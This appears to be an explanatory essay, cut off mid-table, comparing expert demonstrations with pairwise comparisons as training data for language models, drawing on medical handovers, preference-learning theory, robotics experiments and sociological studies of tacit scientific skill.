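# Whether expert demonstrations convey tacit judgment that pairwise comparisons miss

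## Tacit judgment and two ways of teaching it

Members of a profession hold each other's work to standards that no manual fully describes. Developers who want a language model to meet those standards often ask practitioners for training data. The two main ways practitioners can provide it are by writing the response the model should give (a demonstration) or by choosing the better of two responses (a pairwise comparison). It is an open question whether demonstrations convey unwritten standards that comparisons miss.

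A doctor's handover at the end of a shift gives a small example of such a standard. The doctor going off duty tells the one coming on each patient's diagnosis, the treatment so far and the tasks left for the night. A good handover often adds what to do if the patient gets worse. Rattray, Ebright and colleagues (2018), in *Content counts, but context makes the difference in developing expertise*, interviewed 35 residents (doctors still in specialist training) at three US veterans' hospitals. One described telling the night doctor to "watch out for this guy to go into alcohol withdrawal" and explaining what to do if he did. In the focus groups for *Qualitative Study on Safe and Effective Handover Information*, many hospital staff considered such if/then statements essential, above all when a deteriorating patient stays on the ward instead of moving to intensive care.

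Doctors mostly pick this up without instruction. The residents told Rattray and colleagues that they had learned it on the job, and that covering the night shift themselves had taught them what the person receiving a handover needs. One trainee quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* complained that many people dismiss handover teaching because they consider handover "intuitive" or "obvious", and that this leads to messy handovers.

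A written rule does exist in I-PASS, a checklist that Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011, which has a heading for contingencies. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) studied 30 Geneva doctors, only two of them with any handover training, as they handed over fictional patients on a simulated Friday evening. In 54 percent of the handovers, the doctor anticipated no trouble. But three senior doctors who had agreed on the essential content for each of the eight cases also left contingencies out of three of them. So the professional norm, the standard that practitioners expect of each other's work, seems closer to "add a contingency when the night doctor needs to hear about the likely trouble now" than to "always add one". Otherwise, leaving it out saves the listener's time. The checklist reminds doctors to consider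 contingencies, but they still have to judge whether to include one.

The Geneva doctors passed on only about half of what the seniors thought essential, and supervisors, who had 6.5 more years of experience on average, did no better than residents. A model trained on those recordings of ordinary work would learn to make similar omissions.

### Stating, applying and recognizing a standard

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small movements and cannot say what they are. The cyclist relies on these movements while attending to the ride, and rides worse when attending to the movements themselves. Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. We pick out a familiar face at a glance, but any description we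 could give would fit millions of other people. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until they learned to apply it at the bedside.

Polanyi argued that people can teach cycling and diagnosis without being able to put what they know into words, because teaching works only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out. A teacher who explains a word by pointing at examples leaves a gap between the examples and the meaning, and a pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher could not say.

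Polanyi accepted that observers can uncover some tacit knowledge, as when a motion study identifies some of the movements that a skilled performer cannot name. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model may also sometimes work out what an expert cannot explain. Tacit judgment here means skill in deciding what is appropriate, which the skilled person cannot fully put into words, though someone else may be able to describe part of it.

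An expert may be able to state a standard, apply it in their own work, and recognize it in someone else's. A senior doctor who tells juniors to mention likely complications in a handover states the standard as an articulated rule. The same doctor applies it by including the right warning in their own handover, and recognizes it when they notice that a colleague's handover is good.

Recognizing good work, describing what makes it good, and producing it are different abilities. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, observed that teachers often find it hard to describe what they are looking for in students' work but have little difficulty recognizing it when they see it. Sadler counts at least fifty published criteria for written composition alone, some as elusive as "flair". On the difference between judging and producing, Sadler cites the eighteenth-century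 poet William Shenstone's remark that every good poet is also a critic, but not every critic is a good poet.

Polanyi thought that masters could teach by example what they could not put into words. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he argues that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master absorbs the craft without noticing, including rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". This is the classic argument for demonstration. But two of Polanyi's main examples, identifying a face and identifying a disease, involve recognition, which an expert also uses to choose the better of two responses. His thesis is a reason to distrust rulebooks, but it does not by itself favor demonstrations over comparisons.

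Recognizing a good answer can also be easier than producing one. A doctor writing a handover note has to think of alcohol withdrawal unprompted, while a doctor comparing two notes, only one of which includes the warning, just has to see that it belongs there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training AI systems from human judgments, rests on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. A demonstrator must know which steps lead to a good result, whereas an evaluator can look at the result alone. The paper draws an analogy with a computer science problem in which finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

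The assumption has exceptions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of yes-or-no questions, where there is hardly anything to evaluate except the answer itself, and acknowledges that judging a novel takes a long time because someone has to read all of it. The advantage also depends on coverage, which is how much of the behavior one wants to teach appears in the responses being compared. If neither note mentions withdrawal, the person choosing between them may never think of it.

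### From expert data to a trained model

A demonstration is a response that someone writes or performs to show how a task should be done. A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. For the handover, an experienced doctor would give a demonstration by writing a complete note, and a comparison by choosing the better of two notes, which a model may well have written.

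Developers usually train on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that a model gives to the example responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Write this as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Given a set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with expert responses, SFT minimizes the loss

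$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data. The loss falls as the expert's words become more probable. A model produces a response piece by piece, and the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, so every word of the demonstration affects the loss, including both the withdrawal warning and the doctor's favorite abbreviations. The formula doesn't distinguish which of these the profession cares about.

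Comparisons need a link between choices and quality. The usual one is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that the judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right]}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three gives about 95 percent.

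A reward model supplies these scores. Developers train it to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first apply SFT, then have people compare pairs of the resulting model's responses, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which makes the language model's high-scoring responses more likely and penalizes it for drifting too far from the SFT model.

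A single score reflects many things. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture for a course on these methods, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. The annotator's choice doesn't include a reason. Several assessors can agree on the quality of a piece of work for different reasons, as Sadler noted of teachers.

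Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, in what *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "supervised learning-like fashion". It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the best model under the drift penalty has a known form, and one can turn that form around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. What remains is a term that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

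$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log g(y_w) - \beta \log g(y_l)\bigr)\bigr], \quad \text{where } g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio $g$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as this ratio rises for the preferred response relative to the other. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the implied probability that $y_w$ is the preferred response is 50 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of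 the other, the implied probability rises only to about 53 percent, so the loss still pushes strongly to separate the two. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight.

Both routes, with or without a reward model, are commonly called preference optimization. But the form of the data does not determine the training method. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train on the preferred responses alone, treating them as demonstrations. This complicates the evidence, because a researcher who compares SFT on expert responses with DPO on expert choices has changed both what the experts supplied and how the model learns from it.

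### Information, extraction and cost

The question of whether demonstrations convey tacit judgment that comparisons miss includes at least three narrower questions, and the evidence can support a different answer to each. One is whether the data contain the information at all.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale evidence that human judgment is partly tacit. The researchers gathered 317 million judgments, including paper acceptances, prizes and readers' votes, on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they trained one model on the texts and verdicts without restriction, and limited others to criteria that could be stated in words or checked with a program. The unrestricted model predicted people's preferences better in nearly every task. On readers' votes for short stories, a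 model using 144 criteria scored 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The unrestricted model scored about 0.73, even after the researchers had allowed for irrelevant cues.

Verdicts can therefore carry information that a long list of stated criteria misses, and a learner does not always need a demonstration to acquire it. It is less certain how far this applies to professional training. Spangher and colleagues used existing verdicts and did not ask experts to compare pairs. They decline to call the gap tacit knowledge because they have only ruled out other explanations. The gap was also smallest where editors or judges deliberately picked winners, the case most like an expert's considered choice, and it disappeared for best-of lists in fiction. They also did not train anything on demonstrations for comparison.

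Even when examples contain the relevant information, a learner may not extract it. A dozen excellent handover notes may reflect the norm about contingencies, yet a model trained on them may learn to warn of alcohol withdrawal for every patient. Sadler similarly argued that one exemplar cannot convey a standard to students, because work can be good in different ways, and that more criteria require more exemplars. Comparisons pose a similar problem, because two notes usually differ in many respects and the learner has to work out which difference decided the choice.

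Demonstrations also take experts' time, sometimes a working day for just one. Tasks in a subset of *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable professional work, took 9.49 hours on average, with a median of 5 hours and a maximum of 100. Rafailov and colleagues remark that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert considers judging far easier than generating. But it is hard to tell which method takes less expert time overall without knowing how many comparisons it takes to replace one demonstration.

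Most experiments test only one of these questions. Suppose researchers train one model on demonstrations and another on comparisons, and the first writes better notes. They have learned how well those training methods extract information with that model. The comparisons may have held the same information, but the training method may have failed to extract it. If the researchers matched the two data sets by number of items, they also haven't accounted for the expert hours each one took. Researchers who search experts' responses for norms the experts never stated are testing whether the information is there, but they still have to show that a model trained on those responses would learn it.

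## What each kind of data can reveal in principle

Whether a kind of data contains information about a norm is easiest to see when there is no limit on how much of it an expert supplies. Suppose an expert compares every possible pair of handover notes for the same patient, each pair many times, and the Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices exactly. Turning the formula round gives the difference between two notes' scores from how often the expert prefers one to the other:

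$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2)}$$

If the expert prefers note A to note B 73 percent of the time, A scores one point higher than B. If they prefer B to note C 62 percent of the time, B scores half a point higher than C. A then scores 1.5 points higher than C, so the expert should prefer A to C 82 percent of the time. Once any one note's score is set to zero, the comparisons determine all the other scores.

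Adding the same number to every note's score would change none of these differences, so comparisons leave one number undetermined for each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, states the general result that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. The missing number does no harm in training. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, with the usual drift penalty, the same model is best under any two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The expert also doesn't have to judge every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that it is enough for a chain of wins to lead from any response to any other.

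What unlimited demonstrations reveal depends on how the demonstrator decides what to write. An expert who always writes the best note produces A every time. This shows that A is best, but not whether B is a close second or a danger to the patient. A less reliable expert might instead write each note with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. This expert writes A about 2.7 times as often as a note that scores one point less, and the logarithm of that ratio recovers the one-point difference, so these demonstrations reveal exactly what the comparisons do.

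A less reliable demonstrator is more informative, because small lapses are more common than large ones and so the frequency of a lapse indicates its size. Likewise, a judge who never makes a mistake reveals the order of the notes but not how far apart they are. Training under a drift penalty requires those distances, because it weighs each gain in score against the drift needed to achieve it.

### Tasks with several steps

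Much professional work consists of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions for such tasks would produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited data could not tell them apart. In its setting there are finitely many states and actions, and each action leads to a next state with known probabilities. A reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

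| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| The choices, in every state, of a demonstrator who uses all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that leaves exactly the same actions optimal in every state |
| The choices, in every state, of a demonstrator who favors better actions in proportion to the exponential of their advantage | Redistribution and potential shaping |
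| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments of behavior | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behavior from a starting state | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of all possible fragments | At least positive rescaling and the rewards of impossible transitions. In some tasks, also any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
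| Noiseless comparisons of complete courses of behavior | At least positive rescaling, plus everything that noisy comparisons of complete courses leave open |

"Noisy" here means that the Bradley-Terry formula holds, with total discounted reward as the score. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted total, so the total for a complete course of behavior changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state.

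When a doctor prescribes a drug that usually cures and sometimes causes nausea, the prescription shows that the doctor thinks the gamble is worthwhile, but not how good the doctor thinks the cure is or how bad the nausea. Asking the doctor to compare what happened to different patients can reveal both. In this respect, comparisons can convey more of the doctor's tacit judgment than demonstrations do. The difference disappears for a single written reply, because each new word is added to the text so far and chance plays no part.

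Finding the best way to act in the same environment rarely requires knowing the full reward. Skalse and colleagues show that behavior from either kind of demonstrator is enough, as are noisy comparisons. Noiseless comparisons of fragments can fall short because a ranking of outcomes does not determine which gamble to take. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined always reduces the ambiguity, though most sources seem to leave similar ones undetermined as long as the environment stays the same.

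Comparisons can therefore reveal any norm in principle, provided that the expert's choices depend on it. This holds even if, as Polanyi argued, experts cannot state all their standards, because the derivation does not require them to state any. But the proofs assume unlimited data, the right model of the expert's errors, and a single reward behind both the expert's own work and their judgments of other work.

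The last of these assumptions can fail. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a paper on teaching robots, cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If a doctor always includes a warning in their own notes but never marks down a colleague's notes for omitting it, no number of comparisons will reveal the habit. But a habit that practitioners do not expect of each other is arguably not a professional norm.

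Demonstrations also require interpretation. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so inferring an aim from behavior requires assuming how the two are related. They consider the true relationship too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by copying the behavior without inferring a reason, but the model may then not learn to recognize when the reason no longer applies.

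### Norms that the model rarely follows

Experts never judge every pair. In the usual procedure the pairs come from the model itself, so what they can teach depends on what the model already writes. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a formal definition of coverage for this case. The reference model has global coverage if there is some finite number $C$ such that, for every prompt $x$ that can occur, every response $y$ and every model $\pi$ that training might produce,

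$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

This means training should never need to make any response more than $C$ times as probable as it is under the reference model. If the reference model follows a norm in 1 percent of its responses and an expert does so in 95 percent, matching the expert means making norm-following responses 95 times as probable on average, so $C$ must be at least 95. If the reference model never produces a response that training should teach, no finite $C$ is large enough.

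Song and colleagues proved that DPO and similar methods, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best model. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs coverage only for models that stay within a limited distance of the reference, because it samples fresh responses during training and can penalize drift wherever it occurs. DPO can't penalize drift toward responses that are missing from its data.

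Training on pairs can change the probability of responses that the data do not contain, because a network uses the same parameters for all its responses. Song and colleagues show that this can let DPO generalize correctly to good responses missing from the data. DPO can also generalize wrongly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, describes missing responses as having "zero gradient signal", meaning that nothing in the loss pushes their probability up, which is too strong as a description of real models. Fresh sampling only helps if something can tell the good samples from the bad ones, and a reward model trained on pairs that never differed on a norm has no direct evidence about that norm.

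A model's coverage of a task begins with pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text before any expert is involved. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) examines this stage and finds that a model is unlikely to cover a task well unless the text does. That text may contain few of the norms that practitioners pass on by word of mouth.

If the model follows a norm in only 1 percent of its responses, few random pairs of responses carry direct information about that norm. A pair does so only if one response follows the norm and the other does not. The chance of this is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2 percent, so only about 10 of 500 random pairs differ on the norm.

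Suppose that following the norm adds 0.5 to the score, and that the two responses are otherwise equally good. The expert then chooses the one that follows the norm 62 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the norm raises or lowers the score by this amount would learn, on average,

$$1 + 0.62\log_2 0.62 + 0.38\log_2 0.38 \approx 0.04 \text{ bits}$$

from each such pair, where one bit would settle the question. No choice between two options can provide more than one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and these choices provide far less. All ten together yield less than half a bit. In 13 percent of cases most of the ten choices would go against the norm, and in another 18 percent they would split evenly.

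Suppose an expert writes one response, and it follows the norm. This is 95 times as likely if experts follow the norm 95 percent of the time as it is if they follow it 1 percent of the time, like the model, since $0.95 / 0.01 = 95$. With pairwise comparisons, reaching odds of 95 to 1 on whether the norm raises the score would take, on average, about 37 pairs in which only one response follows the norm. Finding that many would take nearly 1,900 random pairs.

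Part of this advantage comes from the numbers chosen for the example, in which experts almost always follow the norm in their own work but only slightly favor it in others' work. Suppose instead that a single score explained both, and that the expert's probability of writing a response was proportional to the model's probability times the exponential of the score. A norm worth half a point would then raise the rate of norm-following responses from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the norm would have to be worth about 7.5 points, and an expert who cared that much would choose the norm-following response in more than 99.9 percent of the pairs that differ. One such pair would be enough to show the preference, and it would take about 50 random pairs to find one.

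So one demonstration is as informative here as about 50 to 1,900 random pairs, depending on how strongly experts reward in other people's work what they do in their own. If a response takes an hour to write and a comparison takes a minute, 50 comparisons take slightly less time than the demonstration, while 1,900 take about four working days. Experts may well reward a norm less strongly than they follow it. Two handover notes can differ in dozens of ways, and a judge in a hurry may prefer the clearer one without noticing that only the other mentions alcohol withdrawal. How often this happens is an empirical question.

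The disadvantage of comparisons also shrinks quickly as the norm becomes more common. If 10 percent of responses follow the norm, 18 percent of random pairs differ on it, and at 50 percent, half of them do. Developers can take advantage of this with iterative DPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes, by alternating between training the model and collecting new comparisons of its latest responses. If early rounds make the norm a little more common, more pairs in later rounds will differ on it. But early rounds may also leave the norm as rare as before, or make it rarer.

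Developers can instead pair each model response with one that an expert wrote. With the rates in the example, 94 percent of such pairs would differ on the norm. But the expert's response is itself a demonstration, and it brings the norm into the data. When both responses come from similar models, they can differ too little for a comparison to reveal the norm. In preference data for general-purpose models, the two responses often express much the same values.

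### Accidents and degrees of error

A demonstration contains its writer's habits and accidents along with the norms. If handover notes had 1,000 possible incidental features, such as beginning with the patient's age or using a dash, and each occurred independently in half of all notes, one note would contain about 500 of them. About 62 would appear in all of four notes, and about one in all of ten. A learner looking for what four demonstrations have in common could therefore mistake many incidental features for norms, while 500 comparisons contain only a few pairs that bear on a rare norm. An experiment with personal emails compared these two amounts of data.

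It helps if the learner knows how the model usually writes. When an expert uses a feature that the model already uses half the time, the evidence favors "experts always do this" by only 2 to 1, compared with 95 to 1 for the rare norm. But the learner can mistake a personal habit for a norm if the model rarely does the same thing. If a doctor has a favorite abbreviation that the model uses in 1 percent of its notes, it will stand out as clearly as the withdrawal warning. More notes by the same doctor would only strengthen the mistake. Notes by other doctors would correct it, unless they all picked up the same habit by training at the same hospital.

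Comparisons are much better at showing that a common feature is irrelevant. If half of all responses have the feature, two random responses will differ on it half the time, so about 250 of 500 pairs are informative. If the feature is irrelevant and other differences average out, the response that has it should win about 125 of those pairs, give or take 8. If it adds half a point, that response should win about 156. The 500 comparisons can therefore show quite reliably whether a common habit matters, even though they provide almost no evidence about the rare norm.

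Demonstrations also do not show how bad it is to depart from them. Ten excellent notes might all mention withdrawal and spell the drug's name correctly, but they would not show which omission or error a night doctor could tolerate. The optimal demonstrator in the analysis by Skalse and colleagues has the same limitation, since its data show which actions are best but not by how much. Learning which fault is worse requires seeing an expert choose between two flawed notes, or seeing a demonstrator who lapses often enough for the lapses to be counted.

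The SFT loss does not supply the missing information, because it does not depend on the consequences of writing something else. If the model gives a dangerous alternative and a harmless synonym the same probability, each lowers the probability of the expert's word by the same amount. Preference data can distinguish the two, but only if the dangerous alternative appears in a pair.

### Using both kinds of data

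Robotics researchers combined demonstrations and comparisons well before chat assistants became common. Bıyık and colleagues described demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as more precise but narrow. In their method, DemPref, a person first shows the robot what to do. The robot makes an initial estimate of what the person wants, then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements selected to refine that estimate. The researchers proved that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because the robot can use the demonstrations to decide what to ask.

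In one set of simulations, a simulated person with known preferences gave the learner zero, one or three demonstrations and then answered 25 comparison questions. With one demonstration, the learner needed 10 questions to reach an accuracy that took 30 without demonstrations in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task, and 20 in a task with the Fetch robot arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 well-chosen comparisons. On the Fetch task, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers attributed this to the quality of the demonstrations, which are harder to produce for the arm, and said that more of them made the learner more confident in a wrong estimate.

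Another set of experiments compared 15 questions alone with 15 questions plus one demonstration, using 100 randomly generated sets of preferences in each of four tasks. The demonstration clearly improved the estimates, especially when only a few questions had been asked. But it was an ideal demonstration, the highest-scoring of all the movements in a stored set of 500,000 questions.

The researchers also asked 15 people to train a real Fetch arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants preferred the robot trained on both kinds of data. Many had struggled to steer the arm, so their demonstrations were poor. The robots trained only on demonstrations had sometimes learned to put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that they did not reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer to them than in training. The demonstrations had shown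 that people wanted to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, but not how to trade one off against the other.

These results support combining the two sources but reveal little about tacit norms. The programs already had a short list of everything that might matter, such as the arm's height and its distance from the obstacle, and only had to learn how much weight to give each item. When nobody has stated a professional norm, a large part of the problem is discovering that it belongs on the list. The robots also chose their questions to be informative, whereas random pairs of responses from a language model can easily miss the point at issue.

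*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, distinguishes support expansion, which makes a model do things it almost never did before, from policy reshaping, which changes how often it does things it already did. SFT expands support if the demonstrations contain steps the model would hardly ever take, and reshapes the policy if they mostly show a preferred style or format. Preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs usually reshapes the policy, because both responses tend to be things the model could already write. It can also expand support when the preferred responses come from a much stronger source.

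On this account, SFT is the more natural way to introduce a norm the model hardly ever follows, while preference optimization suits one it follows inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues add that SFT on narrow data can amplify superficial regularities, which is consistent with the accidents that survive in the example. They also warn that a model trained only on experts' text is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. If it begins a handover note with a mistake no expert would make, the demonstrations contain no example of how to continue.

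The boundary between expansion and reshaping depends on how rare a behavior must be to count as absent. Zhao and colleagues define this with a threshold but do not fix its value, and they present the two categories as tendencies that can overlap. A norm that appears in 1 percent of responses could therefore fall on either side. It would be almost undetectable in 500 random pairs, but in 50,000, about 1,000 pairs would differ on it, enough to establish even a half-point preference beyond reasonable doubt.

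## Laser builders and toolmakers: what people learn by watching experts

Polanyi's main examples of tacit knowledge were familiar skills such as cycling. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories, where a simple test of whether a pupil had learned to build a laser was whether it worked.

The device was the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser". Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but a current through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA laser avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

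In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser. Collins interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through visits, phone calls or transfers of staff. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

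This is weaker evidence than is often assumed that some knowledge passes only from person to person, because the written sources were incomplete partly by their authors' choice. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. And since a phone call consists only of words, some of what personal contact supplied must have been possible to say.

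The experts also did not know everything that mattered, so they could leave out something essential or insist on something unnecessary. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed, only because of previous experience, that another group's laser depended on a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

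### Why experts leave things unsaid

Collins later studied a measurement that only one laboratory seemed able to make. A material's quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational wave detectors, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million.

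Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how physicists at Glasgow University learned the technique. They spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and never got above 20 million. The crystal turned out to be worse than Checkhov had thought. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week, including 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

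Collins distinguishes five reasons why such knowledge stays unstated, and assigns several details of the sapphire work to more than one of them.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the expert does not state it | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back, or a journal has no space for it | How good a vacuum to use in trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realize the learner needs to hear it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread |
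| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey what pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | How much grease to put on the thread |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without realizing that it matters | Aspects of choosing and greasing the thread |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their native language | None of importance |

The last kind is closest to Polanyi's idea of knowledge that its holder cannot put into words, and it played no major part. Much of the rest was unspoken but could have been put into words. A book by the Moscow group even mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also showed a crystal on a very short suspension, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group had been using a different grease, steel piano wire instead of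 silk thread, and much longer suspensions.

The group's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. Before working with Checkhov, the group would have been tempted to accept a value if they got it several times in one morning. Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing such a result. Collins points out that a published paper could convey much of this in a few sentences by reporting how many attempts the measurement took at first and how many it takes now.

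A stated rule could therefore replace a demonstration for some of this knowledge, but only after someone had realized the rule was needed. With a demonstration, the learner can pick up the expert's thread, grease and timing even if neither of them knows which of these matters. *Show or Tell?* offers some experimental support. In a cooperative teaching game, teaching through language suffered more than teaching by demonstration when teacher and learner perceived different things, but the demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

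Pairwise comparisons would have helped with some parts of the sapphire technique and not others. If Checkhov had only chosen between pairs of set-ups devised by the Glasgow group, and all of them used piano wire, no choice would have introduced silk, which is an example of the coverage problem. Comparisons could have helped with the amount of grease, though. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that when you see the band of grease on the crystal, "there's a feel for what's enough". An expert with that feel could look at two greased crystals and choose the better one, so even knowledge that words cannot convey may be easy to express in a comparison.

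Checkhov did make judgments of this kind. The group's leader recalled that Checkhov would watch them work and suggest a small change that improved things, or warn that another would make things worse, which it then did. The Glasgow group was therefore learning from both demonstrations and corrections. It also had an instrument that scored every attempt. A junior doctor who writes a handover note has no such instrument, and may never find out that the night doctor needed a warning.

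### Watching and being taught to make stone tools

Neither of these case studies included a group that only watched. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, ran a controlled experiment that did. They wanted to know how early humans passed on the skill of striking sharp flakes from a stone, which goes back 2.5 million years. They recruited 184 students at the University of St Andrews and randomly assigned them to five conditions:

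- **Reverse engineering.** Learners practiced with a hammerstone and a piece of flint, and saw only the flakes their tutor had made.
- **Imitation or emulation.** They could also watch the tutor make flakes, but the two could not interact.
- **Basic teaching.** The tutor could also slow down, turn to give the learner a better view, and adjust the learner's grip by hand.
- **Gestural teaching.** Tutor and learner could also use any gestures, but no sounds.
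- **Verbal teaching.** They could also talk.

Each learner had five minutes to learn and then had to make as many good flakes as possible from a single piece of flint. An experimenter trained in toolmaking taught the first person in each chain of up to five or ten people, and each learner then tutored the next. The participants produced 6,214 pieces of flint large enough to assess.

The researchers used payments to separate watching from teaching. In the three teaching conditions, tutors earned more if their pupils did well. In the imitation condition, demonstrators earned more if they made good flakes while being watched, so they had a reason to concentrate on their own work.

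The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first learner in a chain on three of their six measures. A flake counted as usable if it could serve as a cutting tool.

| Condition | Share of flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 blows | Total quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 55% | 3 | 13.0 |
| Imitation or emulation | 58% | 4 | 15.7 |
| Basic teaching | 72% | 6 | 15.4 |
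| Gestural teaching | 72% | 7 | 19.8 |
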